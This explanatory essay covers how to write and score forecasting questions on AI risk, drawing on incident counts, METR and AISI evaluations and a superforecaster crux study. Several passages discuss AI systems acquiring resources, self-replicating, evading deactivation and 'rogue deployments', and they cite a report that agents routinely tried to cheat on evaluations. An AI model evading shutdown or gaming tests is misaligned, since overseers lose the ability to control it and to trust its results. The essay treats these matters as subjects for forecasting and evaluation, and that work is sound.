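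### Counting vulnerabilities and incidents

Counts of cyberattacks are a middle option for resolving questions, between test scores and single disasters. They can change within months and don't depend on whether one particular attack passes a threshold. They can also include ordinary attacks, where the NCSC found AI's effect.

Epoch AI counted software vulnerabilities rated High or Critical at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 (2.4 times the baseline) and 262% above it in May (3.6 times). A question asking whether the count would triple should therefore resolve NO for April and YES for May. A resolver who misread "262% above" as 262% of the baseline would wrongly resolve the May question NO.

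The rise coincided with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI suggests that funding could also explain it. Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, received only one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The 21 organisations also used the model, so they are a poor guide to software in general.

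It isn't clear whether a higher count is bad news, because defenders found these flaws and each one they repair is one fewer for attackers. A vulnerability count indicates how much defenders are finding. To measure danger, a question would also need to count the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available.

Breach reports measure harm more directly. A question about the number of breaches reported to a privacy regulator could resolve without proof that AI caused any change. But a rise from 200 a month to 800, for example, could have another cause, such as one flaw in a widely used product.

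The UK's official count covers only serious incidents. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives the NCSC's count for the year to August 2025 as 204 nationally significant incidents, or about four a week, 18 of them "highly significant". The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate was still about four a week in April 2026, but most incidents now came from foreign governments instead of criminals. The steady total did not reflect this change in attackers, and it did not indicate the autumn's rise.

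Small counts also vary proportionally more by chance. If incidents are independent and their underlying rate is constant, a yearly count typically varies by about its square root, which is about 14 (7%) for a count of 204 and about 4 (24%) for a count of 18. A rise of a third would be strong evidence that the underlying rate had changed if the count started at 204, but could easily be chance if it started at 18. Real incidents cluster when one group attacks many victims, so actual counts vary more than this.

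A good count question needs a fixed source. Polymarket's *Total crypto hack value in 2026?* resolves on the sum of the year's "Amount lost" entries on one page of the data site DefiLlama. It has several thresholds for the same total, so readers learn much more than they would from one yes/no question. In August, traders gave a 91% chance of more than $1.5 billion, 47% of more than $2 billion and 17% of more than $2.5 billion.

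Orrery's page on a related market, *Over $1B crypto hack value in 2026?*, gives rules for revised or missing data. If DefiLlama revises its data before the total passes the threshold, the latest numbers count. If the data disappear permanently, the resolver can use other credible sources. The first rule seems to favour YES slightly, because a total that briefly passes $1 billion and is later corrected to $950 million would already have settled the market.

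The question also needs a baseline, preferably the same months of an earlier year, because a difference between spring and autumn may be seasonal rather than part of a trend. Organisations take time to record vulnerabilities, so the May total in Epoch AI's figures will keep growing after May ends. Unless both periods get the same time for late entries, the newer total will look too low.

Finally, the question needs a rule for changes in reporting. Breach reports can rise because a new law requires them, publicity makes victims more willing to come forward, or a regulator opens an easier online form. A workable question might ask whether a named country's privacy regulator will record at least three times as many breaches by unauthorised access in the last quarter of 2027 as in the last quarter of 2025, using the figures published six months after each quarter. If the legal duty to report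 changed between those quarters, the resolver would count only breaches that the old rules covered, and would annul the question if the regulator did not publish enough detail to identify them.

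## Questions on an evaluator's finding, and sets that combine wordings

A question can resolve on the published conclusion of an outside evaluator, such as METR or AISI. This avoids relying on breach counts, which reveal little about what the strongest models can do, or on the rating of a developer, which has a product to sell. One question of this kind did unusually well in a study looking for questions that could settle an argument about AI risk.

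The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median worried participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median sceptic began with 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, debate and video calls, these figures had moved only to 20% and 0.12%. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of the catastrophe.

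### A question that mattered to both sides

The crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar aims would conclude that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real conditions or close simulations, and the evaluator decides what counts as "effective". If evaluators disagree, a panel determines what most of them believe.

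| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| YES, after about ten minutes' thought | 40% | 1% |
| YES, after about an hour's thought | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if YES | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if NO | 22.8% | 0.1% |

A YES would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but she thinks one is unlikely. In the worried group, some thought a YES would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. A NO would make the group a little less worried, because years would have passed without these abilities appearing.

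One sceptic objected that models might only barely meet the criteria, and that a model with the abilities wouldn't necessarily use them to hurt anyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found several criteria confusing. On one reading, a model built for specialised hardware would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers, which is much harder than the other requirements.

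### An evaluator's judgement and a raw score

AISI later gathered evidence on parts of the question by testing seven models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that make up autonomous replication. With ten attempts per task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent suitable servers and handle cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks require. AISI concluded that the models could not yet perform every part of replication.

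Newer models have long overtaken those seven, but the result still shows how wording can change a question's answer. A question asking for more than 50% in three-quarters of the families would have resolved YES, while a question about AISI's conclusion would have resolved NO. AISI's conclusion is closer to the underlying worry, since a model that can't pay for its servers can't keep running for long, however well it does everything else.

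METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also moves closer to the crux by assessing the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But it concerns agents used inside those companies, so a resolver would have to decide whether such a finding is enough evidence about evading deactivation "in the wild".

An evaluator can use much more evidence than a single score contains. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, information from the companies about how they use agents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also lists "noteworthy absences of evidence", which no benchmark can measure. An evaluator can also discount misleading successes, such as those achieved by cheating, which might still count as passes in a question about the raw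 score. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the evaluator as well as the models. They can't extrapolate METR's standard for "effective" the way they can extrapolate a score from earlier scores, and METR might change it. Evaluators also choose what to study. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR gave low priority to a specific threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on more general skills. So the crux could resolve NO because nobody drew the required conclusion.

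An evaluator's labels can also saturate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began in 2025 to complete "expert-level" hacking tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. A question on whether models would reach expert level would have resolved that year, even though GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every run on AISI's hardened network in 2026.

### Measuring what a question is worth

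Rosenberg and colleagues use two measures of a crux. The value of information is the expected change in one person's forecast of the final outcome. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction in disagreement between two people.

Both rely on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probabilities for the same event:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. If p is the right probability, this is how much better a forecaster can expect to score by saying p instead of q, under a rule that scores the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Let U be the final outcome and C the crux resolving YES. Then

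value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)).

In an example from the study, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that the crux resolves YES. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% after a YES and fall to 15.7% after a NO:

KL(0.28, 0.20) = 0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9) = 0.00797

KL(0.157, 0.20) = 0.157 × log(0.785) + 0.843 × log(1.054) = 0.00266

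value of information = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux provides about 2% of the most she could learn, which is fairly good by the study's standards. The METR question provided a median of 1.35% for the worried group and 0.90% for the sceptics. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's best question, the medians were only about 5% and 10%.

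A question about a dramatic event can have zero value on this measure. One candidate crux required AI to play an essential part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030, and a breach to kill or injure at least 100 people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's published data and code, a sceptic called Eve gives this a 15% chance. Her forecast of existential catastrophe is 3% whether or not these conditions are met, so the question's value to her is zero. That value depends on the choice of U, and existential catastrophe is a poor choice for a health minister, who has to protect hospitals and would still want to know the answer.

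A question is also of little use if everyone already expects the same answer. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes an August 2025 pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups considered a score above human level on RE-Bench uninformative because many of them expected it by 2027. But if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, nearly closing the gap. With so few participants, these figures are only suggestive.

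For the value of discrimination, the disagreement between forecasts a and b is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a).

The measure is D now minus the expected D after the crux resolves. The two people usually disagree about the chance of a YES, so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

For the METR question, the middle pair in their ranking was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was worried. Blake gave a 0.20% chance of catastrophe, which would be 0.22% after a YES and 0.196% after a NO. Yael gave 22.9%, which would become 30.5% or 19.4%. Their D is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after a YES and 0.401 after a NO. They gave the crux a 15% and a 31.5% chance of a YES, which combine to 22.2%. The expected D is therefore

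0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466,

a reduction of 0.026, or about 5%.

In ordinary percentage points, their disagreement would shrink from 22.7 to an average of about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to percentage points.) Only a NO would reduce the disagreement, and a YES would increase it. The question would still reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

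Both measures assume that people know how they will react to news, which is doubtful. Worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. But during the study, several lowered their forecasts substantially because governments were paying more attention to AI.

### Repairing a single wording

A panel can resolve a question that no published source would settle. For a question about US regulation, the study planned to have ambiguous cases decided by a panel of experienced forecasters, with equal numbers recommended by each side. The plan was less careful for a question on whether there would be a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI safe. The worried group was to choose the whole panel, so the sceptics might not have trusted it, and its ruling could have resolved the question without settling the argument. Both groups gave a YES a 5%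 chance, but a YES would have cut the worried group's median risk estimate to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged.

A panel does not necessarily know more than the forecasters. *AI safety forecasting questions* acknowledges this about a question on how much extinction risk comes from the first training run of a given size.

A question can also be about what a later panel will say. For the sceptics, the study's most informative crux was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. This question is easy to resolve with a survey, but the answer is still an opinion about the risk.

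The institute later misreported the answers to a question of this kind. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that began in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each one as closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true, and that a share of votes isn't a probability. The institute then corrected its wording.

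The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and everyone else the moderate one. She should answer 25%, the chance that a randomly selected panellist will choose the rapid scenario, even though she gives it no chance of winning the vote. To learn how likely it is to win, the institute would have to ask whether it will get more votes than any other scenario.

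Another fix is to rule out a YES based on one developer's statement alone, so that a company can't settle the question by being cautious or by boasting. The METR crux comes close by requiring a conclusion from an evaluation project, although it doesn't explicitly exclude a developer's own safety team. But a rule like this fails when the company has most of the evidence, as Anthropic did about the espionage campaign of 2025. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers often rely on their own private tests, which outsiders have trouble checking.

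Finally, a writer can ask separately whether somebody will run a test and what the result will be if they do. A 45% forecast that METR will report a pass could mean a 90% chance that it runs the test and a 50% chance of a pass if it does, or the reverse. The study told forecasters to assume that Gallup would run a particular poll on 1 January 2030, and asked whether at least 15% of respondents would name AI as the most important problem. It didn't also ask whether Gallup would run the poll, and if Gallup doesn't, nobody can score those forecasts.

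A forecast of an evaluation's result "if run" can also mislead, because an evaluator with a small budget may test only models that already look dangerous. The forecast then applies to those models and may not match the score an average new model would get.

### Four questions about one capability

Even with these repairs, each question depends on one kind of evidence, so it helps to write a set of questions that covers several kinds. Suppose the worry is that an AI system can break into a company's network and steal chosen files, without human help, while a security team responds to alarms. The invented questions below are about 2027, and each would accept evidence published by 30 June 2028.

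| Anchor | Question | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Will an AI system steal the files in at least half of its attempts on test network R? | At least ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. Results on a successor network count only if the testers rerun an older model and its score is similar. |
| Independent finding | Will AISI, METR or another evaluator independent of the developer conclude that a model has this capability? | Neither a score nor a developer's statement is enough. A panel of three, named in advance, rules on conflicting findings. |
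| Disclosure | Will a developer report that a model has this capability, or that it treats the model as having it? | The described ability counts, whatever the developer calls the risk level. Models used only internally count. |
| Event count | Will country Q's cyber agency record at least 20 intrusions in which AI carried out most of the steps? | The agency must publish its counting rule. The question is annulled if it publishes no count. |

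R would have to be a real network with active defenders, and someone would have to agree to run it. The score question therefore needs a companion question on whether the testers will publish a result for R, and the event question needs one on whether the agency will publish a count.

The disclosure question can't simply use the developers' risk levels. OpenAI's High level includes automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI was already applying safeguards for that level in early 2026, so the answer to a question about it could have been yes on the day the question opened. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google's. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026. Describing the capability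 avoids these differences, but the resolver has to read each developer's report more closely.

### Reading the forecasts together

Suppose two forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | Score | Independent finding | Disclosure | Event count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 25% | 60% | 45% |

A and B agree about the test, so more arguments about benchmark trends won't settle their disagreement. A expects evaluators to confirm the capability but thinks few criminals will use it, or that the agency won't be able to tell when they do. B may think that R is easier than a real company's network, or may expect evaluators to avoid a firm conclusion while developers add safeguards as a precaution. Asking whether any evaluator will publish a conclusion, positive or negative, would help to distinguish these explanations.

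B's higher forecast for the event count is consistent with a low forecast for the finding, because the count also includes intrusions in which attackers use weaker models on companies with no security team. Averaging B's four answers would give 52.5%, which isn't the probability of any particular outcome.

The answers also don't show how the questions depend on one another. A gives the score an 80% chance and the finding 70%. If A's forecast for the finding would be 80% after a YES on the score, it must be 30% after a NO, because 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If it would be 70% either way, A thinks the score has no bearing on the evaluators' conclusion. One conditional question, such as how likely the finding is if the score resolves YES, would distinguish these cases. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its study did not measure how its cruxes were related, so it can't say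 how people would react if several resolved YES together.

### The cost in attention

The four questions, their two companions and one conditional question make seven forecasts, which would take most of a working day at an hour each. The adversarial collaboration took much longer, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group.

Hurrying can even change whether a scenario raises or lowers a forecast. Participants considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%, well above its starting forecast. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the starting forecast. Individual answers varied widely, but two careful forecasts may be more useful than seven quick ones.

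A set can also spread forecasters too thinly. The Metaculus question on Cybench had eight or nine participants, and dividing such a group among four questions would leave about two for each. Even with 11 people in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found that chance could change the order of many cruxes. If different people answer each question, a gap between the forecasts for the score and the finding may only mean that optimists chose one question and pessimists the other. The organisers should therefore have the same people answer the whole set, and pay them if necessary.
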